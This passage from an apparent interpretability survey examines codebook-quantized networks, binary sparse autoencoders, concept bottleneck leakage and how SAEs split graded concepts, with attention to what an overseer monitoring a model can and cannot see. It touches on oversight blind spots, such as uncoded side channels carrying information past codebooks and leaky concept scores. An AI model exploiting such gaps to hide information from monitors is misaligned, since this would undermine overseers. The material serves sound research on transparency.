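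Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the jump begins to form well before the final layer, but the middle layers may already be computing the prediction of the next token. Measuring the output only at the last position also misses anything the model stores there for later tokens, so two activations could lead to the same next word and still differ in ways that matter a sentence later.

To isolate the MLP layers, Finlayson and colleagues also removed the preceding text in some experiments, leaving only a marker for the beginning of the text. One of these experiments checked which script the model would write in as they moved an activation from the English basin to the Chinese one. In normal use, attention keeps bringing in information from the rest of the text, which could push the activation back or carry it over a barrier, so these experiments don't show where the boundaries lie in ordinary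 use. But the basins are not simply a product of missing context, because the pattern of growth in length looked similar with the context restored, and the refusal experiment used a real conversation.

A concept can take many values even when the boundary in activation space is real. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees has two outputs, but its sensor can measure any temperature. Similarly, a model asked whether 23 degrees is warmer than 20 could give the same answer across a wide range of activations. If the prompt asked for the temperature itself, the same range might produce many different answers. Whether a region is stable therefore depends on the prompt and how the output is measured, as well as on the activation.

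Whether error correction erases gradations also depends on its type. The function r above would erase them, since strengths of 0.8 and 0.9 both become 1. Hänni and colleagues leave features with continuous values to future work. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention the possibility that layers return a stray activation to a surface on which natural activations lie. Suppose dates lie on a circle of radius 1, and noise pushes an activation out to radius 1.2 at an angle of 40 degrees. A layer could restore the radius to 1 and leave the angle unchanged. The output would then be stable against movement off the circle and still respond smoothly to movement around it. Finlayson and colleagues likewise expect that very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts, may lie along a manifold.

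Results for single concepts partly fit this picture. Wurgaft and colleagues found that probability changed smoothly along the curves for months, letters and ages, as it did for weekdays. Along straight lines between the same endpoints, probability jumped between values that were not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any value of the concept. Janiak and colleagues also used straight lines, so some of the jumps they found could occur because those lines pass through activations the model does not naturally produce.

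But the studies also changed activations at different layers. Wurgaft and colleagues changed them near the end of the model, which leaves few layers to sharpen a gradual change into a jump. Janiak and colleagues changed them after the first layer, and got smoother curves when they did so after the seventh. The steps that Gupta and colleagues found on the weekday curve also came from changes at an early layer. Wurgaft and colleagues also averaged over 16 prompts, which could hide jumps. If the model's output switched abruptly from Tuesday to Wednesday at a slightly different point for each prompt, the average would still change gradually.

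A better comparison would move activations along a continuous concept's curve at an early layer and examine the output for each prompt separately. Steps in the output would suggest that later layers correct the concept towards a few fixed values, while smooth change would suggest that they only return activations to the curve.

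## Training a network to use a finite set of codes

Researchers can also train a network so that certain layers are discrete, meaning they can output only vectors built from a finite list. The method is vector quantization, an old technique from signal processing. It replaces each activation with the nearest entry in the list, or with the sum of a few near entries. The list is called the codebook, and each entry is a code. An overseer could review every use of each code.

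### Picking a code

Suppose a layer has a codebook with three codes, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The activation (0.9, 0.3) is at squared distances of 0.10, 1.30 and 0.20 from them, so the layer outputs the nearest code, (1, 0). It also outputs (1, 0) for the activations (0.8, 0.1) and (1.1, 0.2), so later layers get the same input in all three cases. Changing the original activation to (0.9, 0.4) makes the squared distances to the first and third codes 0.17 and 0.13, and the output jumps to (0.7, 0.7).

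One code is often too coarse. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, therefore let a layer pass on the sum of k codes. They pick the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to the activation, which compares directions and ignores lengths. In the example the cosines are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89, so with k = 2 the layer adds the first and third codes:

(1, 0) + (0.7, 0.7) = (1.7, 0.7)

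The sum is closer in direction to the original vector than either code alone, but it is almost twice as long as the original, so training has to correct the length. If training halved the length of every code, the layer would still pick the same two, and their sum would be (0.85, 0.35), with a squared error of only 0.005.

A code is either in the sum or out of it, whereas an SAE would give each direction in the sum its own strength. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), a study of on-or-off SAEs, points out a second difference, that the codebook is part of the model and an SAE is not.

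### Learning through a choice

Networks learn from gradients, which state how the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. Picking the nearest code interrupts this. A slight change in the activation usually leaves the code the same, so the gradient is zero and the layers before the codebook have nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator:

output = a + sg(c − a)

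Here a is the activation, c is the chosen code, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the bracket as a constant. The output equals c, but its derivative with respect to a is 1, as if the layer passed the activation on unchanged.

Suppose the gradient at the output is (0, −1), so a larger second number would lower the loss. The estimator applies this gradient to the activation. A step of size 0.1 moves (0.9, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.4), and on the next pass the layer picks (0.7, 0.7), whose second number is larger. (In practice, training changes the weights that produce the activation.) The gradient is only approximate because it is computed at the output but applied at the activation. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes such gradients as biased but effective.

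van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, used this estimator in the VQ-VAE, a network that compresses images or sound into codes and rebuilds them. Its loss has three parts:

rebuilding error + ‖sg(a) − c‖² + β‖a − sg(c)‖²

The second part pulls the chosen code towards the activation, and the third keeps the activation close to the code. With a list of 512 codes, a VQ-VAE compressed photographs to about a forty-third of their original bits, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurred. On another set of small photographs it scored 4.67 bits per dimension, where lower is better, against 4.51 for a comparable network with continuous codes. When van den Oord and colleagues compressed speech, the reconstructions kept the words but changed the intonation.

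### Codes that go unused

In large codebooks, most codes often end up unused, a problem known as codebook collapse. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, trace it to parts of the network learning at different speeds. Each training step moves only the codes that the layer picked, but it also changes the earlier layers, which shifts every activation. An unpicked code stays where it is while the activations drift away from it, so it becomes even less likely to be picked.

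*NSVQ* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) compared image models with 65,536 codes each. VQGAN, an older design, used about 900 of them, or 1.4%. In one variant, shortening the codes from 128 numbers to 8 raised the share to 100%, and several newer methods reach 100% with the full 128. A code counts as used if it appears even once in the test images. The share used is also a weak guide to quality, since error scores ranged from 2.10 to 2.88 among methods that used every code. Another common remedy is to reset idle codes to recent activations, which *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) found to improve the rebuilt images.

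When some codes go unused, an overseer has fewer to inspect, but fewer codes are left to cover everything the network represents. In one small language model that Tamkin and colleagues trained, each codebook started with 10,000 codes, and most were inactive by the end. One layer used only 11. But starting with fewer codes made the model less accurate, so the extra codes seem to help during training.

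### Counting the bits

A layer that picks one of 10,000 codes passes on at most log₂ 10,000 bits, or about 13.3. If it picks eight different codes and their order doesn't matter, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible sets, so the limit is 91 bits. With a hundred codes, the limit is 804 bits. Tamkin and colleagues compare these figures with the 16,384 bits in a vector of 1,024 numbers stored at 16 bits each.

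That comparison overstates how tight the restriction is for attention layers. The largest model in the study has 410 million parameters and 24 layers, with 16 attention heads in each. In its attention version, each head outputs only 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits, which its own codebook reduces to 91 bits. The model's 384 codebooks can together pass on about 35,000 bits for every token. They contain 3.84 million codes, and an overseer doing a full check would have to examine all but the idle ones.

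These are upper limits, because codes carry less information when some are used much more often than others. In a one-layer model, Tamkin and colleagues found that a few codes were active very often and most hardly ever.

### One hundred hidden states

Tamkin and colleagues first tried codebooks on a task whose hidden variable they knew. An artificial machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and moves at random from each state to one of ten possible successors. A four-layer transformer receives a run of digits, such as 180039 for the states 18, 00 and 39, and has to predict the next digit. To do this, it needs to work out which state the machine is in. It might also help to represent each state together with the first digit of the next one, which adds 686 combinations. Each MLP layer has 128 neurons, far too few to give every state and combination its own neuron.

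The researchers put a codebook after every attention head and every MLP layer, and set k to 1. Many codes then each stood for a single state. For example, code 2543 in one MLP layer was active on the 0 of state 40. On average, when a state's code was active, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time. For comparison, the researchers found the best neuron for each state and set its threshold so that it was active on the same share of the state's appearances as the code. For these neurons, the average was 70.5%. Individual neurons are a weak baseline, because superposition already gives us reason to expect them to be polysemantic. A linear probe or an SAE would have been a stronger one.

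They then tested whether the network uses the codes. During a run, they replaced the active codes in the MLP layers with the codes for a different state and let the rest of the network run normally. Across 500 random swaps, the predictions shifted almost completely to those for the other state. When the new codes represented a state and a digit together, the match was nearly exact. Changing a single MLP layer had a much smaller effect because several layers store the state. An overseer who swapped the code in only one layer could wrongly conclude that the network barely uses it.

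The swaps are good causal evidence, and unlike ordinary steering, they don't require choosing a strength. But they come from the network whose performance the codes reduced most, which is also the network with the clearest evidence for one code per state. Without codebooks, 96.8% of the moves the network generated were ones the machine could make. With one code per codebook, only 63.7% were. Larger codebooks and k = 128 brought the figure back to 95.8%, and using codebooks on the attention heads alone brought it to 96.4%.

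### The cost in a language model

For ordinary text, Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They tried putting the codebooks on either the attention heads or the MLP layers. In one version, they split each MLP output into 16 pieces and gave each piece its own smaller codebook.

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
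|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 410M, attention, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, MLP in 16 pieces, k = 64 | 2.57 | 48.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410M, attention, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, MLP, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |

With eight codes per attention head, the model predicts about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. Comparing every activation with thousands of codes also slowed it from 14.8 to 4.6 tokens per second, or to 7.2 with a fast search method. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) cites this slowdown and the changes to the architecture as reasons to look for another approach.

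In the version with eight codes per head, the researchers found codes for months after a preposition, years in the 2000s and names that begin with B. They also found codes that stay active through whole passages on one topic, and used these to steer the model's text towards a topic. In one test, they switched on football codes at every token. The share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when they replaced one of the eight codes in each affected head, and to 95% when they replaced all eight. When steered towards video games, the model continued the prompt "The war was fought" with a passage about a game's release and good reviews.

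Two details make these results less impressive. Replacing all eight codes removes everything else the head would have passed on. The evaluation also identified topics by keywords, so any text that contained "game" counted as about video games, even if it described a football match.

### Larger models

The simplest way to use codes with a larger model is to fit a codebook to its activations after training, without changing the model, as *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) does. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this for models up to Llama 2 7B. Their method picks a code for each word at one layer and uses the codes to rebuild the activations at a higher layer. To test a code, they removed its direction from the activation for a whole sentence and measured how much a probe's accuracy fell.

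The results depend heavily on the model. Removing a code lowered accuracy by 93% for RoBERTa on film reviews, compared with 50 to 75% for two kinds of SAE. For BERT on news topics, accuracy fell by 13%, compared with 64% for an SAE. For Llama, it fell by between 2 and 13%, and plain clustering did slightly better on all three datasets. Even the 93% fall is hard to interpret, because it left the probe right on only 6% of reviews, when guessing would get about half of them right. Removing the direction must therefore have reversed most of the probe's answers instead of only deleting information.

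The network that rebuilds the higher layer also receives the lower layer's unquantized activations. The researchers included them so that the codes wouldn't have to carry low-level detail, but as a result, good rebuilding can't show that the codes are sufficient on their own.

Other researchers have built codebooks into much larger models to improve performance. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch and adapted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A team at Shanghai AI Laboratory then scaled the design up to 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion tokens (*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, 2026). Their model averages the activations of four successive tokens, and the team calls this average a concept, whether or not a person could name it. The model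 splits the average into 32 pieces, each with a codebook of 128 codes. Choosing one code for each piece would give 32 × 7 = 224 bits for every four tokens.

In practice the model doesn't choose. It predicts a probability for every code and passes on the weighted average. If it gave (1, 0) a probability of 60% and (0.7, 0.7) a probability of 40%, it would pass on

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.7, 0.7) = (0.88, 0.28)

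This isn't in the codebook, and it is almost the same as the original activation, (0.9, 0.3). As the probabilities vary, the output can move continuously between the codes. Van den Oord and colleagues ran into this problem in 2017, when they tried a softened version of vector quantization and the network learned to undo it, so no quantization took place. The 8.9-billion-parameter model also adds the average to a token-level vector that never passes through a codebook.

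The design seems to help training. The model reached the final loss of OLMo-3-7B, the standard model it is based on, using 51.3% as many training tokens. Part of that gain comes from its extra parameters. In a shorter comparison, a standard model of the same size did slightly better, though it used more computation. The result is evidence that predicting a summary of the next few tokens is useful, but it doesn't show that a model of this size could run on codes alone.

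*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) shares the aim of Tamkin and colleagues and works at a similar scale to the Shanghai model. Its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, has built-in concepts, but each one is a direction rather than a code. The 410-million-parameter model from 2023 is still the largest described here that was restricted to a finite set of codes as it ran.

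### Codes as evidence about ordinary networks

Tamkin and colleagues were surprised that the language models in Codebook Features could work under such a tight limit, and they suggest that the underlying computation "is or can be made sparse". Their comparisons favour the view that training can make it sparse over the view that the models were using something like codes all along.

In one experiment, Tamkin and colleagues froze the 410-million-parameter model and trained only its attention codebooks. Next-token accuracy was 31%, against 46% when the whole model could adapt. In the state-machine task, the share of valid moves dropped from 96% to 58%. Evidently the original activations didn't fit the codes well, and training had to change the network to suit them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who reads the codes is interpreting a new network. An overseer studying a model already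 in use can't assume that its codebook version represents things the same way.

The poor fit doesn't show that the original concepts were continuous in value, either. A sum of codes without strengths would also lose information if the model had a finite list of features that vary in strength. The researchers also didn't fully tune the frozen versions, which could account for some of the gap.

Even in the new network, the codes may cover only part of what passes between layers. If only the attention heads have codebooks, each MLP layer can still add any vector to the residual stream. Suppose an MLP layer writes a suspicion of 0.37 along some direction. The next layer can read that number exactly, but no record of codes would contain it. The model in the football experiment had this limitation, because it had codebooks only on attention. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language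 Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem in some models built around named concepts, where a side channel carries unlabelled information past the concepts. When Tamkin and colleagues' design has codebooks on both attention and MLP layers, everything the layers add to the stream comes from finite lists. In the state-machine task, this version needed a high k to stay accurate.

Using a finite list of codes also doesn't guarantee that each code has only one meaning. In the later layers of the state-machine network, different states often shared a code, mostly when they led to similar predictions. Sharing a code does little harm to the network's predictions, but an overseer can't tell from the code which state the machine is in. Most codes in the one-layer language model made sense to the researchers, but many in larger models did not. Some codes were active next to the relevant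 word instead of on it. For example, one code for fighting was active on "the" but not on "quarrel" beside it.

A concept can be continuous even if a network represents it with discrete codes. A network can approximate a temperature by using different codes for different ranges, or by combining several codes. Choosing eight codes out of 10,000 allows enough combinations for very fine steps. The boundaries between the codes would then come from the codebook, not from the temperature.

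The amount of precision worth keeping may also vary between inputs. In *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022) let networks choose among several codebooks for each vector, with a penalty for using larger ones. On some tasks, the networks did better when they could also leave the vector continuous.

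## On-or-off features and what they cost

Unlike a codebook, an SAE gives each active feature a strength, which can be any positive number. Researchers can make that strength discrete by restricting it to 0 or 1. This should make features easier to read if the strengths mostly carry noise or unrelated information, but it should do harm if they carry something the network needs.

### What a strength can carry

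A feature's strength may reflect the degree of a concept or confidence that the concept is present, as with the weak "deception" reading discussed earlier. An overseer could use either if they knew which it was. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. That definition leaves out degree, so it doesn't help an overseer interpret the difference between a weak reading and a strong one.

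The strength can also carry information unrelated to the feature's label. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose give an example in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, from the small open model SmolLM2-135M. They divided one feature's range of strengths into ten bands. In the top seven, the feature was active inside docstrings, the explanatory notes in Python code. In the lower bands, it was active in a wide range of text unrelated to code. A weak reading therefore didn't mean that the text was slightly like a docstring, and someone who looked only at the strongest examples would have given the feature too narrow a label.

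SAE training does little to discourage features from carrying information in how strongly they activate. An on-or-off feature can carry at most 1 bit per token. If the decoder can distinguish 16 levels of strength, an active feature can carry up to 4 more bits. The usual measure of sparsity counts only how many features are active, so these extra bits don't affect it.

### Forcing strengths to 0 or 1

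Quirke and colleagues removed those bits by starting from a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and replacing each remaining strength with 1. In the three-number example from the first section, the strengths (2, 0, 0, 1) would become (1, 0, 0, 1), and the squared error would rise from 0.01 to 1.01. Doubling the length of the dictionary's plural-noun direction would undo this increase, but only if plural nouns always had a strength of 2.

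Most of the experiments used a skip-transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input and has a direct linear path alongside the dictionary. To score a feature, the researchers had Llama 3.1 read 40 excerpts that activated the feature and write an explanation. The model then used the explanation to separate 50 other excerpts that activated the feature from 50 random ones, with a perfect separation scoring 1.

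In SmolLM2-135M, the binary features scored at least as well as the continuous ones at every layer and every k. But they rebuilt the layer's output less accurately, and the language model's predictions got worse when the researchers replaced the original output with the rebuilt one.

The binary features' advantage in interpretability also depended on the averaging method. Some binary features were active very often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. These frequent features were mostly hard to interpret. For example, if 99 features are each active on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one is active on 50% and scores 0.5, the plain average is 0.90. Weighting each feature by how often it is active lowers the average to 0.57. With this weighting, the binary features in SmolLM2-135M lost their advantage and often scored slightly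 lower than the continuous ones.

The weighted score better indicates how well an overseer will understand the features active on a typical token. The plain average may matter more when the overseer is looking for a rare feature, such as one for deception, because a rare feature would barely affect the weighted score.

Quirke and colleagues think that the information once held in weak activations moved into the frequent features. They suspect that some polysemanticity can't be removed, though they say they have no proof. Some of their results don't support this view. In the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary features still scored higher after weighting, 0.80 to 0.66 on one version of the test and 0.70 to 0.67 on the other, although this was a single training run. In SmolLM2-135M, small classifiers built on the binary features were also more accurate at three of the four layers tested.

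The scores can be too high. One binary feature labeled "search" had a perfect score but was inactive on several uses of that word. The test missed this because its inactive excerpts were random and rarely contained anything about searching. The researchers don't recommend binary features for most purposes. They suggest using both binary and continuous features, since each expresses some concepts better.

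### Splitting a scale into bits

Another approach is to penalise features for being active too often. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, tried this on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. For the smaller model, their autoencoder turns an activation of 2,048 numbers into 8,192 bits. Each bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the activation is at least zero, and any number of bits can be on at once. Training takes 512 activations at a time, works out the share pᵢ of them for which bit i is on, and adds a small multiple of

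−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

to the rebuilding error. A bit that is on for 1% of the activations adds 0.07 to this sum, and one that is on for 30% adds 0.52. A second penalty discourages bits from varying together. An ordinary SAE's penalty looks at each activation separately, so a feature that is active everywhere costs no more than several features that take turns.

At layer 11 of the smaller model, Cho and colleagues counted 5,464 features in use, compared with 3,417 for a TopK SAE. Those features had a lower average interpretability score than the SAE's, 0.36 against 0.44. At layer 5, the SAE had both more features in use and a slightly higher score.

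One bit can't represent a shade of red. Cho and colleagues therefore expect their autoencoder to split a continuous attribute, such as the amount of red in a colour, into several features. They didn't trace any particular attribute, but they have indirect evidence from a version that combines bits into a graded strength. With four bits, the strength is

(b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃) / 15

so it can take 16 values from 0 to 1. Moving from one bit to four, with the same number of dictionary directions, cut the rebuilding error by 40% and reduced the number of features in use from 5,464 to 2,841. This would happen if the one-bit version had been splitting graded attributes. It could also happen if graded strengths simply let each direction do more work, whatever information they carried.

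On-or-off features can be hard to name even when they describe a scale exactly. Suppose four features represented a whole-number temperature from 0 to 15 degrees in binary. The feature worth 4 would be on from 4 to 7 degrees and again from 12 to 15, which matches no ordinary concept. Features that each marked a threshold, such as "at least 8 degrees", would be easy to name, but distinguishing the same 16 temperatures would take 15 of them.

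### Graded scores in concept bottleneck models

Strengths can also carry unrelated information in networks that researchers build around named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a network with two parts,

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns an X-ray x into scores for concepts such as "bone spurs", and f predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A doctor can inspect the scores and correct them. Soft scores are usually probabilities between 0 and 1, while hard scores are exactly 0 or 1.

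*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows that soft scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent. Its experiment used images of handwritten digits with all the 4s and 5s removed, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both was always no, so a network given only those answers should not have been able to tell odd digits from even ones. Given the soft scores instead, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

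The researchers had trained g first, without reference to whether digits were odd or even, so its training did not reward it for passing on that information. But a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and a 9, for example, may look more like a 4 than a 0 does. A score can therefore leak other information even when it measures confidence as intended.

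Leakage can be worse when f and g train together and the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, the task was to tell whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the network had concepts for only two of them. A network that used the true values of those two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.875, while one that used soft scores reached 0.999 because the scores also carried information about the third quantity.

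Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes some leakage. On artificial data in which the concepts carried no information about the answer, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that rounding lowered accuracy to about 0.5, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, made by dividing the input space at random, can together reveal much about the input. Hard scores can also lower accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), a network with hard scores correctly identified 65.0% of birds in photographs, compared with 70.8% with soft scores and 91.9% for a network with no bottleneck.

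Galliamov and colleagues propose keeping the scores soft and limiting the information they contain. Their training objective maximises

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − βI(X; C)

where X is the image, Z is an internal representation, C is the concept scores and Y is the correct answer. The last term penalises information about the image, and the middle term rewards information about the answer. On the bird photographs, accuracy with soft scores rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and one measure of leakage fell from 4.69 to 2.01. On a set of animal photographs, some versions lost about a percentage point of accuracy.

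The explanation is less well supported than the results. In some cases, the ordinary networks' scores contained less information about the image than the new networks' scores did, so a reduction in I(X; C) can't explain why the new networks leaked less in those cases. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks discard useful information along with the rest. The middle term can also reward a score for containing more information about the answer than the true concept does, which is a standard definition of leakage.

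Low leakage doesn't guarantee that a network uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that one design has almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. A network can't reliably recognise reptiles if its concepts leave out "scales" and no other information gets through. Espinosa Zarlenga gave a bird classifier 22 concepts and 500 numbers with no assigned meaning, and trained it to answer well when someone had replaced its concept scores with the true values. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a strict network with the same concepts, and correcting its concepts still improved its answers. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were the same as in the strict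 network.

This is good evidence that people can correct a network despite leakage, but weaker evidence that they can use the concepts to check its reasoning. The 500 unnamed numbers account for much of the gain in accuracy, and many small weights can together matter more than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts give only a partial explanation, but points out that so does a strict network with an incomplete list of concepts.

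### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

A concept bottleneck model comes with a list of concepts, so researchers can check what else its scores contain. An SAE has no such list. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, assume that a true list exists and ask what it would cost an SAE to match it. They use three measures:

- The rate R is the average number of active features. Shannon's rate, by contrast, counts bits.
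- The distortion D is the average squared error of the rebuilt activation.
- The polysemanticity P is the average, over all features, of 1 − cos² θ, where θ is the angle between the feature's direction and the closest true concept.

A feature contributes 0 to P if it points exactly along one concept, and 1 − cos² 45°, or 0.5, if it points halfway between two perpendicular concepts.

Their first theorem holds that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never reduce the lowest achievable rate for a given distortion, or the lowest achievable distortion for a given rate. The proof is that a stricter limit rules out some SAEs, and the best of those that remain can't beat the best of the original set. This requires no assumptions about the data, but the same argument would apply to any restriction on the SAEs. The theorem also allows for the possibility that requiring monosemantic features increases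 neither rate nor distortion.

To put a number on the cost, Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts are either present or absent, and that each adds a direction of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. They prove that the best monosemantic SAEs then obey

D + R = average number of concepts present

For each concept present, the SAE adds 1 to the rate if it activates the concept's feature and 1 to the squared error if it doesn't.

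Suppose there are two concepts, and an activation contains both of them half the time and neither the other half. The average number of concepts present is 1. The SAE can use one feature that adds both directions at once, or monosemantic features for one or both concepts:

| Dictionary | Rate | Distortion | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged feature | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two monosemantic features | 1 | 0 | 0 |
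| One monosemantic feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The merged feature is as accurate as the two monosemantic features together, at half the rate. An SAE trained to minimise rate and distortion will therefore learn the merged feature, even if its dictionary has room for both monosemantic features.

It is debatable whether such a pair is really two concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that learns only by rebuilding activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If the activation is always (1, 1) when the pair is present, it could be the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), or of (1.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, 0.6), which are also perpendicular. We could equally call the pair one concept with the direction (1, 1), which would make the merged feature monosemantic. The 0.5 in the table therefore depends on which list of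 concepts we treat as true.

A feature that merges two elements becomes ambiguous when a text contains only one of them. Suppose every training text that asks for a password also threatens to close an account, and the SAE learns a single "phishing" feature for both. A genuine bank notice might contain only the threat. The best strength for the merged feature would be 0.5, the same as for a text that contained both elements at half strength, so an overseer couldn't tell the two texts apart from the strength alone.

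Merging two concepts into one feature can lower both rate and distortion even when the concepts don't always occur together. Suppose an SAE has room for two features to represent three concepts. A and B appear together on 20% of tokens, B alone on 10%, A alone on 5% and C alone on 30%. The best monosemantic choice is one feature for B and one for C, with a rate of 0.6 and a distortion of 0.25. Replacing the B feature with one that is active only when A and B are both present lowers the rate to 0.5 and the distortion to 0.15.

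In this setting, the paper's condition for merging A and B is met when A is present in more than half of the cases where B is. Mencattini and colleagues stress that co-occurrence, not correlation, causes the merging. Two unrelated concepts that are each present 90% of the time would meet the condition. But two concepts that are each present on only 1% of tokens, as is more typical of the features SAEs look for, would have to be strongly correlated to meet it.

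The calculations behind these numbers leave out much of what makes real activations difficult. They assume that the concepts are all perpendicular, which is impossible under superposition. They also assume that each concept is either present or absent, which ignores differences in strength. Omitting a concept at strength 2 would add 4 to the squared error instead of 1, and D + R would no longer be constant. Finally, they assume that each feature's direction is a plain sum of true concept directions. The general pattern doesn't seem to depend on all of these assumptions, since Mencattini and colleagues found the same trade-off in SAEs trained on 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions.

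Nobody has the true list for real language models, so researchers rely on substitutes for P, such as Quirke and colleagues' automatic scores. Mencattini and colleagues checked nine substitutes on existing SAEs for Google's Gemma. They compared pairs in which one SAE's rate and distortion were no higher than the other's, and expected that SAE to be more polysemantic. For one group of SAEs, a score based on explanations written by a language model ranked 89% of these pairs the wrong way round, compared with 50% by chance. This is a reason for caution about the apparent gains from binary features. But the theorem applies only to the best possible SAE within each limit. Trained SAEs can fall short of it by different amounts, so some of the reversals may come from the SAEs rather than the score.

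## Reading graded concepts from a model's activations

An SAE can merge two concepts, so that an overseer finds one feature instead of two, but it may also split one graded concept among many features. This can happen because dates, temperatures and character counts lie along curves in activation space, while an SAE describes activations using only separate directions. "Discrete" here refers to the SAE's description, even if the model's own representation is continuous.

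### One curve, many features

Bhalla and colleagues work out what an SAE can do with a curve. The best outcome is subspace capture, in which a small, fixed group S of directions rebuilds every point on the curve:

‖x − Σ cᵢ(x)fᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x on the curve, summed over the directions i in S

As before, the fᵢ are directions and the cᵢ are their strengths. The group may have no more directions than the curve's subspace has dimensions. A circle lies in a plane, so two directions should be enough, and their strengths then act as coordinates in that plane.

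The alternative is tiling, where each feature covers one stretch of the curve. In its cleanest form, called shattering, one feature turns off and the next turns on as a point moves along the curve. In dilution, several features are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the curve. The total number of features is then much larger than the number of dimensions, and no small group of features describes the whole concept.

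Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose the curve lies in k dimensions, k of the SAE's directions span those dimensions, and the SAE rebuilds each point with an error of at most λ. Let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. If

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

then those k directions alone rebuild every point with an error of at most a constant times λ. For a circle, μ must be below 1/3, so all the directions must be more than about 70 degrees apart. For a curve in six dimensions, like the one for character counts, they must be about 85 degrees apart. Two near-duplicate features anywhere in the dictionary break the condition. The theorem also assumes that the k directions exist, and that an ideal procedure chooses the strengths in place of the SAE's own encoder. It therefore doesn't show that training leads to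 capture.

To test what SAEs learn in training, the researchers made artificial 128-dimensional activations, each the sum of points from four of 48 shapes, which included circles, spheres, helices and line segments. They then trained SAEs with 512 features, varying the number that could be active at once from 3 to 25. With very few active features, unrelated shapes shared features. With a moderate number, a compact group of features spanned each shape's subspace, and with many, dilution occurred. The capture score peaked at about four active features, but the groups were easiest to recover at about 8 to 16, so no single setting was best on both measures, even in this test, where the researchers knew all the shapes.

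They also trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, most with about 33,000 or 66,000 features, and found dilution. The rebuilt curves kept improving as features were added, even when there were already many more features than dimensions in the curves. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features for the final digit, each active every tenth year, and others for the decade. An overseer who looked up 1987 might find features for "ends in 7" and "1980s" but none for the year itself.

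In an example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the temperature curve, and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but an overseer can't tell from either one that the features belong to one scale.

SAEs of different designs shared few individual features, but they produced closely matching layouts for a given curve. Position on the curve is therefore a more stable measure than the strength of any one feature.

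### Finding the features that belong together

An overseer could try to recover the scale by grouping the features that represent it. Their directions are a poor guide, because two features that jointly capture a plane may be perpendicular, and two that cover neighbouring stretches of the scale need not point in similar directions. Patterns of activity are more useful, because features that capture the scale jointly are active together, while features that each cover a separate stretch are not active at the same time. But features may also be active together because their topics often occur in the same text, or because both are active almost everywhere.

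To separate these cases, Bhalla and colleagues recorded only whether each feature was on (s = 1) or off (s = −1). They then fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

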